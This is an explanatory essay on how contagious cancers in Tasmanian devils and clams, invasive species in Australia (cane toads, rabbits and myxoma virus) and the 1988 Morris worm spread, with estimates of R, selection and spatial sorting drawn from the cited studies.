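A disease that kills most of the animals it infects selects strongly among them. Epstein and colleagues looked for the effects in 294 Tasmanian devils, sampled at three sites before and after the disease arrived. They compared the frequency of gene variants at more than 90,000 positions in the genome and picked out the 2.5% of positions that had changed most at each site. In two regions of the genome, the changes from all three sites overlapped, after only four to six generations.

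The estimated advantage of the rising variants averaged between 16% and 38%, depending on the region and site. A variant with a 30% advantage would grow from a fifth of the population to nearly half in five generations. But the advantage estimates are very uncertain, and some ranges run from zero to over 100%.

Five of the seven genes in the two regions affect cancer or immunity in other mammals, but a quarter of the regions that the researchers drew at random also contained at least one gene linked to immune response, cell growth or cell death. The genes' functions are therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between three separate populations. However, *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression reveals early influence* (2024) cites another study that found no significant genetic difference across the devils' range.

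Some devils mount an immune response to the tumour. In *Demonstration of immune responses against devil facial tumour disease in wild Tasmanian devils*, Pye, Hamede and colleagues (2016) found antibodies in six of the 52 animals they tested, and gave the first evidence that tumours can regress. Researchers have since recorded more regressions, but genes, immunity and survival are still only loosely linked. *Boost or Bust?*, a study from November 2025, notes that devils lacking a particular immune gene are more likely to make antibodies against DFT1, and that selection may be favouring the loss of this gene at sites with a long history of disease. But the loss doesn't necessarily help an infected devil survive.

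Storfer and colleagues describe an analysis of how quickly devils became infected. Particular combinations of devil and tumour genes accounted for about 32% of the variation, devil genes alone for 12%, and tumour genes alone for 8%. They take this as evidence that host and tumour are evolving in response to each other.

### The dispute over R

Early models predicted that the disease would wipe out the devils. An infection that spreads through chance encounters usually slows as its hosts become scarce, but devils seek each other out to mate even when few are left, so the number of bites per animal need not fall much. Later work found that density does matter to some extent. Storfer and colleagues add that sick devils mix less with others, that females' home ranges have shrunk and overlap less, and that many infected females live long enough to breed once more.

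In 2020 Patton and colleagues claimed to have measured the slowdown from 51 tumour genomes. Such methods infer how fast a disease spread from its family tree, because many branches split off within a short time when it is spreading fast. They concluded that R for two of the tumour's lineages had risen to about 3.5 and then fallen to about 1, so the disease had become endemic, persisting at a roughly steady level.

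Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, rejected both the data and the method. Patton's team had read each stretch of tumour DNA only about nine times, too few to identify mutations reliably. When Stammnitz's team searched the same data for mutations that every DFT1 tumour shares, they missed a median of 47% of them. Patton's team had also reported a mutation rate more typical of a virus than of a mammal's cells, about 1,300 times higher than Stammnitz's team's estimate. Most of the supposed mutations were therefore probably errors, and a tree built from errors can't be used to estimate R.

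Members of the original team replied in 2025 with a preprint, *Response to "No evidence that transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism"*. They conceded that they had filtered the data poorly, and a reanalysis brought their estimate of the mutation rate close to their critics' figure. They reported that R still fell to about 1 in both their own data and the critics'.

This deals with the mutation rate but not obviously with the critics' other main objection, that neither group had sampled tumours at random. Both had chosen them to cover as many places, years and varieties as possible, which stretches the outer branches of the tree and can make recent spread look slower than it was. Running the analysis on both sets of tumours doesn't remove this bias, because both sets have it. The fall in R is plausible, since no epidemic can keep R at 3.5 for long in a shrinking population,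 but the genome data haven't established it. Even an R of 1 wouldn't prove that either species had evolved, because fewer contacts would also lower R.

The two groups disagree less about whether the devils will survive. Stammnitz and colleagues call the outlook uncertain but cite models in which the species persists at low density. In one model that Storfer and colleagues describe, the tumour died out within 50 devil generations in 57% of runs, both survived in 22%, and the devils disappeared in 21%. In a newer model that lets devils and tumours evolve, devils survived in 77% of runs, including the 50% in which the tumour also survived. Storfer and colleagues compare the 77% with the earlier 57%, but the 57% leaves out the runs in which both survived. With those included, devils survived in 79% of the earlier model's runs, so adding evolution barely changes their chances but makes coexistence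 with the tumour more common. Neither model makes a full recovery likely, and how dangerous DFT2 will be remains unknown.

### Cancers that travel through seawater

Most of the known contagious cancers occur in clams and mussels, even though these animals barely touch one another. The disease resembles leukaemia: cancer cells multiply in the animal's body fluid and escape into the sea, where other bivalves presumably take them in as they filter water for food. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria, bivalve transmissible neoplasia* (2023) estimates that one clam lineage is more than 200 years old. Its chromosomes are still breaking and rearranging. The dog tumour, by contrast, does not have an unusually high rate of small mutations, and *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* (2012) found DFT1 relatively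 stable. The instability that Nowell considered central to a tumour's evolution is evidently not necessary for a cancer to survive for a long time as a parasite.

Infection is not always fatal. The 2025 paper *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* describes 21 infected clams from Maine. Nine developed heavy disease and died, 11 carried the cancer for a long time without getting worse, and one improved. Tank water contained detectable tumour DNA only when cancer cells made up more than about 24% of the cells in a clam's body fluid. If that holds in the sea, clams that keep the cancer below that level pass on little of it.

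Some of these lineages have crossed between species. Yonemitsu, Giersch and colleagues (2019) found the same cancer in two mussel species, one in South America and the other in Europe (*A single clonal lineage of transmissible cancer*). In June 2026, Weinandt, Child and colleagues reported an outbreak of contagious cancer among soft-shell clams in Puget Sound, across the continent from Maine (*Atlantic to Pacific*).

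### Escaping one host and spreading among many

*Transmissible cancers, are they more common than thought?* gives four requirements for a tumour to spread to a new host: it must shed cells, the cells must survive the journey, they must find somewhere they can invade, and they must then adapt to the new body and evade its immune system. The cells travel through bites, mating or seawater. In vertebrates, evading the immune system is usually harder than reaching a new host, because the body normally rejects another animal's cells just as it rejects a mismatched transplant.

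DFT1 avoids immune rejection partly by displaying few MHC molecules, the surface proteins that help immune cells recognise foreign tissue. The dog tumour appears to do something similar. Devils also have little genetic diversity, which may have made the earliest transfers easier. DFT2 still displays MHC molecules, so it is less clear how it spreads.

If a tumour meets all four requirements once, it spreads to one new host. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) mentions rare human cases of this, in which cancer passed to organ recipients with suppressed immune systems or from a mother to her fetus. The cancer cells had escaped their host but had no regular route to a third person, so the lineage ended there, with R well below 1.

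How far a lineage spreads after its first escape depends on R. If R is below 1, the expected number of animals affected, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which is two animals when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Even a lineage with R above 1 can die out by chance. If the number of animals each one infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the probability q that the lineage dies out satisfies q = e^(−R(1−q)). About 69% of lineages would die out with R at 1.2, and about 3% with R at 3.5, the disputed peak for DFT1.

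*Transmissible Cancer Evolution* proposes that contagious tumours appear regularly in nature, but most vanish because the conditions for spreading are so rarely met. This is hard to test because a cancer that infected three foxes and died out would leave almost no trace. Biologists also examine few wild animals for cancer, and *On the need for integrating cancer into the One Health perspective* called the nine lineages known in 2021 a gross underestimate. The count has since risen to 14. Thirteen are in Tasmanian devils or bivalves, so the kind of animal a tumour arises in may matter as much as any trait of its cells.

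## Invasive species: cane toads and rabbits in Australia

Introductions of animals and plants to new places are better documented than contagious cancers, because people often wrote down what they released and where. Those records give a rough idea of how often an introduced species gets out of control.

### How often an introduced species becomes harmful

Biologists call a species alien if people have moved it outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident, and established if it then maintains a population there. An established alien species is invasive if it has also spread and researchers have documented harm to nature. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, present the findings of IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. They count more than 37,000 established alien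 species worldwide, and about 200 new ones turn up every year. A little over 3,500 of the established species, or between 9 and 10%, are invasive, but the share differs a lot between groups.

| Group | Species known to be invasive | Share of the group's established alien species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

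Roy and colleagues put the worldwide cost of invasions in 2019 at more than $423 billion, which they consider a gross underestimate. Damage accounts for 92% of that total, and the other 8% is spending on managing the species. The documented cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970, though part of that rise may be because more people are recording costs.

These percentages leave out the species that arrived and failed to establish. An older rule of thumb, the "tens rule", includes them: about 10% of introduced species establish themselves, and about 10% of those spread, so about one introduced species in a hundred would become a problem. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, checked the rule against vertebrates that people had moved between the two continents. About half of them established, and about half of those spread, or about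 one in four overall. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, compared the published evidence for six leading hypotheses and found the tens rule among the three with weaker support.

The IPBES total measures harm rather than spread, so its apparent agreement with the rule's second step does not confirm that step. It also counts unstudied species as harmless. The 50% found for vertebrates may be too high for introductions in general, because people who release an animal on purpose tend to pick one they expect to survive, and failed releases are easier to forget. *Biological Invasions*, an overview of the field, reports that most new arrivals fail to establish. The risk varies so much by kind of species that a single rate for all of them is of little use.

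### What helps a newcomer

Whether an introduced species establishes itself depends partly on how many animals arrive and how often, which ecologists call propagule pressure. Like a contagious cancer with R at 1.2, a lineage with one founder and an average of 1.2 offspring per individual dies out by chance about 69% of the time. With ten founders whose lineages fare independently, all ten die out only about 2% of the time (0.69¹⁰). Animals that have to find a mate will do worse than this when there are few of them.

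Australia's foxes may be an example. According to *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes*, people released foxes from the United Kingdom near Geelong, Victoria, at least five times between 1845 and 1873. In total, they released between the high tens and the low hundreds of animals. Foxes became established in a nearby district only between 1874 and 1878, then spread west at about 20 km a year.

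Enemy release is the idea that a species does better in a new place because its predators, parasites and diseases did not come with it. The Serengeti's wildebeest benefited in a similar way, without moving, when rinderpest disappeared. Jeschke and colleagues found more support for enemy release than for the tens rule, but they also report that support for the leading hypotheses has been declining. A species that has lost its enemies might have spread anyway, so finding that its parasites are missing is not enough to show that their absence caused the spread.

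Many invasions also start late, and a species can stay in one district for decades before it spreads. Part of the delay may come from a small starting population. Ten animals that double in number every year need ten years to reach about ten thousand, which is still not many on a continent. Roy and colleagues describe other delays that end when the surroundings change, such as when a competitor is removed or an animal that carries the species' seeds arrives. They warn that present damage is a poor guide to future damage, because some species that will become invasive later have already arrived.

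### The cane toad's accelerating front

In 1935 people brought roughly 100 cane toads to Queensland, in northeastern Australia, to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads soon became pests. They are poisonous, so few predators can keep their numbers down, and they eat native animals.

At first the toads spread by roughly 10 km a year. NESCent's *Rapid Evolution in Cane Toads* gives a later speed of 50 km a year, and the biologist Rick Shine, quoted in Popular Science's *Australia's Invasive Cane Toads Have Evolved To Hop Even Faster*, puts it at about 60. *Comparisons through time and space suggest rapid evolution of dispersal behaviour*, by Alford, Brown and colleagues, also describes a fivefold acceleration. Exponential growth alone doesn't explain this, because a population whose members always move in the same way should spread at a roughly steady speed once established.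 Either the land had become easier to cross or the toads had changed.

Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, found that the toads had changed. The researchers waited ahead of the front and measured the legs of every toad they met over ten months as the invasion passed. The toads with the longest legs for their size arrived first and shorter-legged ones followed, according to passages from the paper quoted in The Irish Times' *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*. In Queensland, relative leg length was greatest in newly arrived populations and then declined over 60 years.

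Toads at the invasion front differ in more than leg length. *Locomotor performance in an invasive species* (Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, 2010) found that they had more endurance than toads from long-settled areas but were no faster. Radio tracking showed that they also moved more often, went further each time and kept to straighter paths. At least some of this difference in movement is inherited. A breeding study by Greg Brown and colleagues, described on a University of Waikato blog, found that the offspring of toads from the front moved in straighter lines than the offspring of toads from older populations, and that they resembled their own parents in this. The surroundings could also contribute, since a toad on new ground may have more reason to keep going.

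### How speed can evolve without leaving more offspring

Natural selection could explain the acceleration, because toads that reach empty country first find more food and less competition, and so leave more young. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, argue that the front could have accelerated even without any such advantage, through a process they call spatial sorting.

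Suppose all the toads start from the same line and differ, for inherited reasons, in how far they travel in a year. At the end of the year, only the fastest are at the front, some because they have stamina and others because they keep a straight course. These toads breed with each other because the slow ones are many kilometres behind.

Suppose one toad has one copy of a gene for stamina and its mate has one copy of a gene for moving in straight paths. Each parent passes its gene to half the young, so on average a quarter of the young inherit both. Those young can travel faster than either parent, and next year they will be at the front, where their potential mates are equally fast. Over generations, this produces toads faster than any in the founding population, even without new mutations.

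These toads do not have to leave more young than slow ones. If every toad leaves the same number, the gene for stamina remains as common in the whole population as it was at the start, apart from chance, but it becomes common at the front and rarer behind it. Shine and colleagues compare this to a rowing race in which the organisers pause now and then to swap rowers between neighbouring boats. The good rowers end up together in the leading boats, although the race has no more good rowers than before.

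The researchers checked the argument with a computer model in which an animal's genes affected how likely it was to move but not how many offspring it had. Those genes showed no net change after 500 generations in a population that stayed in place, but genes for moving had become common at the front of an expanding population after 100 generations.

Spatial sorting therefore needs two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and inheritance, but not differences in fitness. Shine and colleagues prefer to treat it as a separate process from natural selection. Someone who compared only how many offspring fast and slow toads leave could conclude that nothing was evolving, even as the invasion reached each new town sooner than its previous speed would have suggested.

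The model shows that sorting can speed up an invasion, but not how much it has done so in Australia. One point in favour of sorting is that speed appears to harm the toads. The traits that help them travel also cause spinal injuries, and the toads that travel most die at a higher rate. But they might still gain more from uncrowded ground than they lose, and Shine and colleagues say they don't have the data to settle the question. *Spatial Sorting Drives Morphological Variation in the Invasive Bird, Acridotheris tristis*, a study of the common myna, also describes the relative roles of sorting and selection as debated.

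An experiment can isolate the effect of fast animals gathering at the front more cleanly than a field study can. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* compared laboratory invasions in which this sorting occurred with others in which the experimenters prevented it by shuffling the animals. After ten generations, the sorted populations had spread 8.9% farther on average. This is much smaller than the toads' fivefold increase, but the toads have had seven decades. Sorting had a larger effect on predictability, making the variance in speed between populations 41.4 times as high, and the two slowest populations were sorted ones. This is probably because only a few individuals found each new stretch of the front, so chance determines which genes they bring.

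Slower animals catch up after the invasion front has passed. *After the games are over* modelled this process, and slow types became more common behind the front because they arrived later, even when slowness brought no advantage. In the long run, slow types can also be favoured if animals that travel well breed less well in crowded conditions. Both explanations would fit the decline in leg length that Phillips and colleagues found in Queensland's older populations.

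Sorting may even help a species to lose its parasites, since a parasite that slows its host gets left behind with it. *Tumor Evolution in Space* applies the idea to tumours, modelling whether the more mobile cells collect at the edge. Tumour cells can sort themselves by speed, but because they don't mate, they can't combine useful genes from two lineages as the toads do.

### Why one shipment of rabbits spread

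Rabbits reached Australia long before they overran it. Five domestic rabbits arrived in Sydney with the first British colonists in 1788, and records show more than 90 further importations before 1859. At least 30% of these led to releases into the wild. Some populations survived near the settlements, but none spread far.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, asked his family in England for rabbits to hunt. A relative later recalled that the family caught only six wild ones, so they added seven grey rabbits that villagers kept in hutches. Thirteen left England and 24 arrived on Christmas Day, so they had apparently bred before or during the 80-day voyage. By 1865 Austin claimed to have killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate. If all of those descended from the 24, the population must have roughly tripled every year.

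In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) used genetics to test whether this one shipment was responsible. They reasoned that if an environmental change had triggered the invasion, several of the older local populations should have started to spread at about the same time. If the arrival of a particular kind of rabbit had triggered it, rabbits across the continent should descend from one introduction.

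Researchers compared the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and France and from eight domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group spread across thousands of kilometres. Four rabbits from Sydney descended mostly from domestic animals, and one from a nearby national park came from a separate British introduction. The large group had both wild and domestic ancestors, as the family story suggests. Its rare gene variants were most common among wild rabbits in southwest England, where Austin's family lived. Its genetic diversity also fell with distance from his estate, as happens when each new population is started by a few animals. Based on DNA inherited only from the mother, the Australian rabbits in the sample trace back to about five females from Europe.

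An earlier genetic study concluded that the invasion came from several introductions. Alves and colleagues reply that the study didn't include rabbits from the European and domestic populations that the Australian ones came from, and that without them it is hard to tell a separate introduction from a branch of the same one. They concede that closer sampling would probably find more local populations with other origins, but their evidence is strong that nearly all the rabbits that spread came from one source.

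It is less certain why Austin's rabbits spread and the others did not. Alves and colleagues think their wild ancestry made the difference. Reports of earlier populations mention tameness, floppy ears and fancy coats, none of which helps an animal survive in the open. The timing in Tasmania and New Zealand supports this, because both had kept domestic rabbits for decades without much trouble before wild stock arrived around the 1860s and numbers rose sharply. However, the samples include only two rabbits from Tasmania and five from New Zealand, and nobody has tested whether the wild genes improved survival.

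The environment had also changed. Sheep and cattle farmers had created large pastures, which gave rabbits a steady supply of food, and had been killing the predators that kept rabbits in check. Perhaps Austin's rabbits happened to be in the right place when conditions became favorable, and occupied the land before any others could. But the older populations had a head start of up to seventy years, which counts against this explanation. The genetic and environmental explanations are also compatible. More releases increase the chance that one of them brings a suitable variant, and such a variant does best where people have already removed the obstacles to its spread.

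The rabbits advanced at about 100 km a year and took 50 years to cover an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. This is the fastest recorded colonisation by an introduced mammal. Farmers abandoned some properties, and long rabbit-proof fences failed to stop the advance.

### A virus against the rabbits

In 1950 Australian scientists tried to control the rabbits with the myxoma virus, which causes only a local skin infection in its American hosts but cripples the immune system of European rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a 2015 review, reports that field trials in the 1930s had failed because scientists held them in dry country without mosquitoes, which carry the virus from rabbit to rabbit. In December 1950 the virus escaped from new trial sites in the Murray Valley during widespread floods, and it spread across much of southeastern Australia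 in one summer. Some places lost 99 to 100% of their rabbits. A contemporary estimate put the deaths in the tens of millions, though the people who made it cautioned that they had little to base it on.

The strain they released killed as many as 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, that strain had become rare in the wild. Researchers tracked the change by injecting laboratory rabbits with virus samples from the field and grading each sample by how many rabbits it killed and how quickly.

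| Grade | Infected laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

Grade 3 strains soon predominated, with some grade 4, and grade 3 remained the most common for the next 30 years. This happened because a rabbit with a milder strain stays infectious for longer, which raises R. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from a sick rabbit's skin, and they don't feed on a rabbit for long after it dies. Suppose the skin becomes infectious after a week with either strain. A rabbit that dies on day 13 can then infect mosquitoes for 6 days, and a rabbit that dies on day 26 can infect them for 19 days. With everything else equal, R is about three times as high for the slower strain.

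Being milder helps the virus spread only up to a point. In experiments, mosquitoes transmitted grade 4 viruses best, because these kept virus levels in the rabbits' skin high for a long time. Grade 1 viruses killed the rabbits too soon, and the rabbits' immune systems controlled grade 5 viruses before they could spread much.

The milder strains of myxoma virus seem to have arisen after the release. Frank Fenner and Ian Marshall, who studied the virus at the time, found no sign that the original stock was a mixture, and none of 127 lines that researchers grew from it let rabbits live longer. How a milder mutant became established is still puzzling. It probably multiplied slightly less well than the other virus in the rabbit where it arose, and a mosquito carries away only a few virus particles, so most mutants must have vanished by chance. Selection within a rabbit and selection between rabbits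 worked in opposite directions, whereas a tumour that stays in one body undergoes only selection within that body.

### The rabbits become resistant

Rabbits that survived myxomatosis bred, and their young inherited whatever resistance they had. To measure this separately from changes in the virus, Fenner and his co-workers collected young rabbits that had never had the disease from Lake Urana in New South Wales each year and infected them with the same standard strain in the laboratory. Over seven annual epidemics, or about seven generations of rabbits, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. The rabbits still caught the disease, but their early immune response contained it better, so a given strain made them less ill. Hot summers probably helped, since infected rabbits are more likely to survive in high temperatures.

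Resistance in rabbits favoured more virulent viruses. A grade 4 virus does not stay in a resistant rabbit's skin long enough to spread well, so a strain that would kill most ordinary laboratory rabbits spreads better. The review gives this as the most likely reason that grade 3 predominated in the field, although grade 4 spread best among laboratory rabbits. Models are consistent with this, with grade 4 spreading best in populations without resistance and grade 3B in more resistant ones. There is also some evidence that more virulent strains were more common in the hot, dry regions where rabbits had become most resistant.

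It is harder to say how far virulence rose after that because, according to the review, nobody had systematically surveyed field strains since the 1980s. Tests on a small number of strains from the 1990s found both highly lethal grade 1 viruses and very mild ones still in circulation. Virulence therefore varied widely, but the tests give little indication of the average. Rabbits' resistance also differed from place to place, so the virus population as a whole may not have been evolving towards a single grade.

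The myxoma virus greatly reduced Australia's rabbit population but did not eradicate it. In the early 1990s, four decades after the virus was released, rabbit numbers were perhaps 5% of their former level in farming areas and 25% in the dry rangelands. Releasing another highly virulent strain was not a simple solution either, because the strains already in the field outcompeted it when researchers tried.

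The history of rabbit control resembles that of drug resistance in tumours, except that the virus used against the rabbits was itself a replicator and could evolve, while a drug does not change during treatment. People wanted the virus to kill rabbits, but selection favoured the variants that infected the most further rabbits. Because the virus needed living hosts, the deadliest variants were not necessarily the ones that spread most.

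### Getting rid of an invader completely

A population can recover even after losing nearly all its members. If the survivors can triple every year, as Austin's rabbits seem to have done, they make up a 99% loss in a little over four years. Eradication therefore requires keeping deaths above births until no breeding animals are left, and then keeping new ones out.

This succeeded on Marion Island, a small, remote island in the southern Indian Ocean. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* reports that people brought cats there in 1949 to catch mice at the weather station. By 1975 the island had over 2,000 feral cats, which were killing large numbers of seabirds. In 1977 people released feline parvovirus, a highly contagious cat virus that withstands the cold. The virus cut the population to about 600 within five years. Trapping and hunting removed the rest, and the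 island has had no cats since 1991.

Parvovirus killed most of the cats on Marion Island, which was the part of the eradication that would have taken hunters longest. Hunters then removed the survivors, which the virus alone might never have done. Immunity to parvovirus does not make a cat harder to trap, and the island was too remote for more cats to arrive unless somebody brought them. On mainland Australia, by contrast, rabbits that survived myxomatosis had millions of square kilometres in which to recover.

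Eradication has had similar results on other islands. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded, with particular success against vertebrates. This rate probably overstates how well eradication works in general, because people are more likely to attempt it where they expect to succeed. Eradication is often infeasible on a large scale, and most attempts in the sea and connected waters have failed. Where it is feasible, it generally costs less than controlling a species indefinitely. Keeping a species out is cheaper still, and this has worked particularly well on islands.

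### Is "invasive" a value judgement?

Some critics object that the label "invasive" mixes biology with human preferences. They are partly right, because the IPBES definition requires harm, and what counts as harm depends on what people care about. Roy and colleagues give the example of introduced pigs in Hawaii. The pigs help alien plants spread through the rainforest, but they are also part of local culture, and people hunt them for food and ceremonies. In reports from some Indigenous peoples and local communities, 32% of the recorded effects of invasive species on quality of life were positive.

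A stronger version of the complaint is that the research itself is biased. According to a reply by Simberloff (2024), Pereyra and colleagues found that papers on non-native species are about equally negative whatever the species, habitat or region, and concluded that the whole field is biased. The pattern needs explaining, but bias is not the only possible explanation. Biologists everywhere tend to study the non-native species that cause trouble, and that alone would make the papers uniformly negative.

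Defenders of invasion science accept that it involves values. *Misleading criticisms of invasion science* defines its subject as including the costs and benefits of invasions "with reference to human value systems". The IPBES definition applies the label "invasive" to only about one in ten established alien species. A more useful reply to critics is that the label combines several claims, and people can check most of them whatever their preferences, such as how fast a front moves, how many rabbits live on a farm and whether a bird has gone extinct. People rely on values to decide whether the result is bad and how much to spend on preventing it.

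Austin reported his 20,000 dead rabbits to the local newspaper as a tribute to the "extraordinary fecundity of the English rabbit". Farmers later abandoned their land because of the rabbits.

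## The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly in universities, companies and government laboratories. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, had written it. He released it on purpose, as Thomas Austin had released his rabbits, but it multiplied much faster than Morris expected. By the next morning some machines were running so many copies that nobody could use them for anything else.

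A worm runs and spreads on its own, whereas a computer virus inserts itself into other programs. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford traces the word "worm" to the "tapeworms" in a 1975 novel by John Brunner, and mentions that researchers at Xerox had built worms to do useful work before Morris wrote his. Some early analysts called Morris's program a virus, but "worm" became the usual name.

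### What Morris wanted

According to the appeal court's statement of facts, which *Case study hacking cyber law* (2010) reproduces, Morris began work on the worm in October 1988 to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. He intended it to exploit flaws he had discovered and spread widely without attracting attention.

The program fits that account fairly well. It had no instructions to delete or alter anyone's files, and it ran under the name of a common system program so that administrators would overlook it. But the people who analyzed it in the following weeks disagreed about how much of the result was accidental. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, found careless errors, which might mean that an unfinished version had escaped. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, noticed that Morris had left meaningful names on the program's parts, which also suggests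 that he released it early.

On the other hand, Seeley saw plenty of evidence that Morris had designed the worm to spread fast and to hamper anyone who tried to stop it. Spafford added that it had no way to stop itself spreading, and that the command to start it was so complicated that nobody was likely to have run it by mistake. Both sides can be right, because Morris evidently meant the worm to reach many machines but had no reason to want dozens of copies on each one, since the extra copies gave it away.

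### One night

The worm could infect only two types of computer, Sun 3 workstations and VAXes, and only if they ran versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. It used faults in two common network programs, one of which handled mail. It also guessed weak passwords and exploited computers that accepted logins from one another without a password. Once inside a computer, it searched that computer's records for the addresses of others to attack.

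Cornell's mail logs, which Eichin and Rochlis cite, show the worm running at 5:02 pm Eastern time and infecting a second Cornell machine two minutes later. This may have been a last test. By about 6 pm the worm was on a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that was open to outside users. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, citing court documents, reports that Morris chose MIT to disguise the worm's origin.

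Spafford's chronology traces the worm from there, though he warns that some computers' clocks were wrong. At 6:30 pm a machine in Pittsburgh infected one at the RAND Corporation in California. People at Stanford discovered the worm at nine. It reached Berkeley just after ten, Princeton half an hour later and Utah shortly before midnight. Princeton's main computer was infected at 12:21 am and crashed. The worm was at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory by about one and at Purdue University by four.

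*Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), from a meeting that the US government's National Computer Security Center held six days later, reports more than 15 infected hosts on one major network at 1 am and about 1,000 infected hosts at 4 am. Together, these figures would imply that the number of infected hosts doubled every half hour. But the first figure covers only one network and is surely too low for the internet as a whole, so the true doubling time was probably longer.

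Seeley reproduces a log from the University of Utah that shows what happened on a single machine. The load average is the number of jobs waiting for the processor, averaged over a minute. It was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening, and a load above 20 slowed the machine drastically.

| Minutes after infection | State of the machine |
|---|---|
| 32 | Load average of 5 |
| 52 | Load average of 7 |
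| 72 | Load average of 16 |
| 77 | 100 processes, the most it could run; unusable |
| 91 | Jeff Forys, who worked there, kills the copies |
| 112 | Reinfected, load average of 27 |
| 120 | Forys shuts the machine down |
| 152 | Reinfected again, load average of 37 |

### One in seven

Morris had tried to prevent this pile-up. Each new copy looked for another already running on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which of them was supposed to quit. If this had worked every time, each machine would have returned to a single copy however many arrived, which in ecological terms is a carrying capacity of one.

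But about one arrival in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Morris designed it this way because, according to court documents described by eWeek, he worried that administrators would protect their computers by programming them to answer, falsely, that they already had a copy. According to eWeek, the worm copied itself anyway after every seventh "yes", but in the program that the analysts decompiled, each new copy decided at random, before asking, whether to ask at all.

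If one in seven copies arriving at a machine never quits, 70 arrivals leave an average of 10 permanent copies. The chance that the machine has no permanent copy after n arrivals is (6/7)ⁿ, which is 46% after five, 21% after ten and about 2 in 100,000 after 70. Spafford records that one machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 am. If every attempt had delivered a copy, about 32 of them would have been permanent.

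A smaller fraction would have slowed the accumulation without stopping it. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) points out that nothing killed the permanent copies, so their number could only rise until somebody intervened. Each copy also kept attacking other machines. In a group of computers that keep infecting one another, doubling the copies on each machine roughly doubles the rate at which new copies arrive at each, so the number of copies grows exponentially even after every machine is infected. Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin as saying that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

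### The copies that should have quit

The one-in-seven rule is the check's famous mistake, but another was that a copy that lost the coin toss did not quit straight away. It first worked through several rounds of attacks and password guesses, which Seeley calculated took at least 15.5 minutes. In that time it would attack at least eight other machines. If all eight attacks succeeded, an average of 8/7 of the new copies, slightly more than one, would be permanent. A copy that was due to quit could therefore replace itself with a permanent one, though in practice many attacks failed.

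This delay may have mattered more than the one-in-seven rule at first. If one copy arrives every minute, t/7 permanent copies have built up after t minutes. The other six sevenths of the arrivals each stay for at least 15.5 minutes, so about 13 of them are present at any moment. The permanent copies take 93 minutes to catch up. That time is the same for any steady arrival rate, and longer if arrivals speed up. Utah's machine was unusable after 77 minutes. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading. That may be true of machines that ran the worm all night, but it is doubtful for the first hour or so.

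Eichin and Rochlis also found several timing faults. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds, none of them found an established copy. They all tried to become the one that later arrivals would check with. One succeeded, and the rest kept running without further checks. Something similar could happen when several copies arrived together at a machine that already had one. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could exceed its time limit, and the newcomer then behaved as if it had not checked for another copy.

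That last fault weakened the restraint as copies accumulated. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made the check fail more often, which let still more copies stay. Orman describes the same effect. In the logistic equation, by contrast, the brake on growth gets stronger as a population approaches its carrying capacity.

A new copy of the worm did not inherit its parent's list of infected machines, so it might attack the machine it had just come from or others its parent had infected earlier.

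The badly chosen one-in-seven rate was still enough to cause runaway growth. Even if the copies that were supposed to quit had done so instantly and the timing had been perfect, a seventh of all arriving copies would have piled up. But correcting that rate alone would not have made the worm as unobtrusive as Morris wanted.

### Stopping it

Restarting a computer cleared the worm but left the computer just as vulnerable, and it was often overloaded again within minutes. Closing only one of the worm's routes in didn't help much either. Staff at Livermore repaired the mail program on one machine and reconnected it to see whether it would stay clean, but the worm got back in. Each route contributed to R, and the remaining routes could keep R above 1.

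Morris phoned Andy Sudduth, an acquaintance at Harvard, who anonymously posted the first full warning at 3:34 am. It gave three steps for blocking the worm, but took more than 24 hours to reach most of its readers because a computer that should have passed it on was cut off for most of the crisis.

Many sites responded by turning off their mail or disconnecting from the network. Eichin and Rochlis found that full disconnection stopped the worm but also kept out the repairs. Turning off mail was worse, since the worm had other ways in. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected, and people there were among the first to work out how the worm operated.

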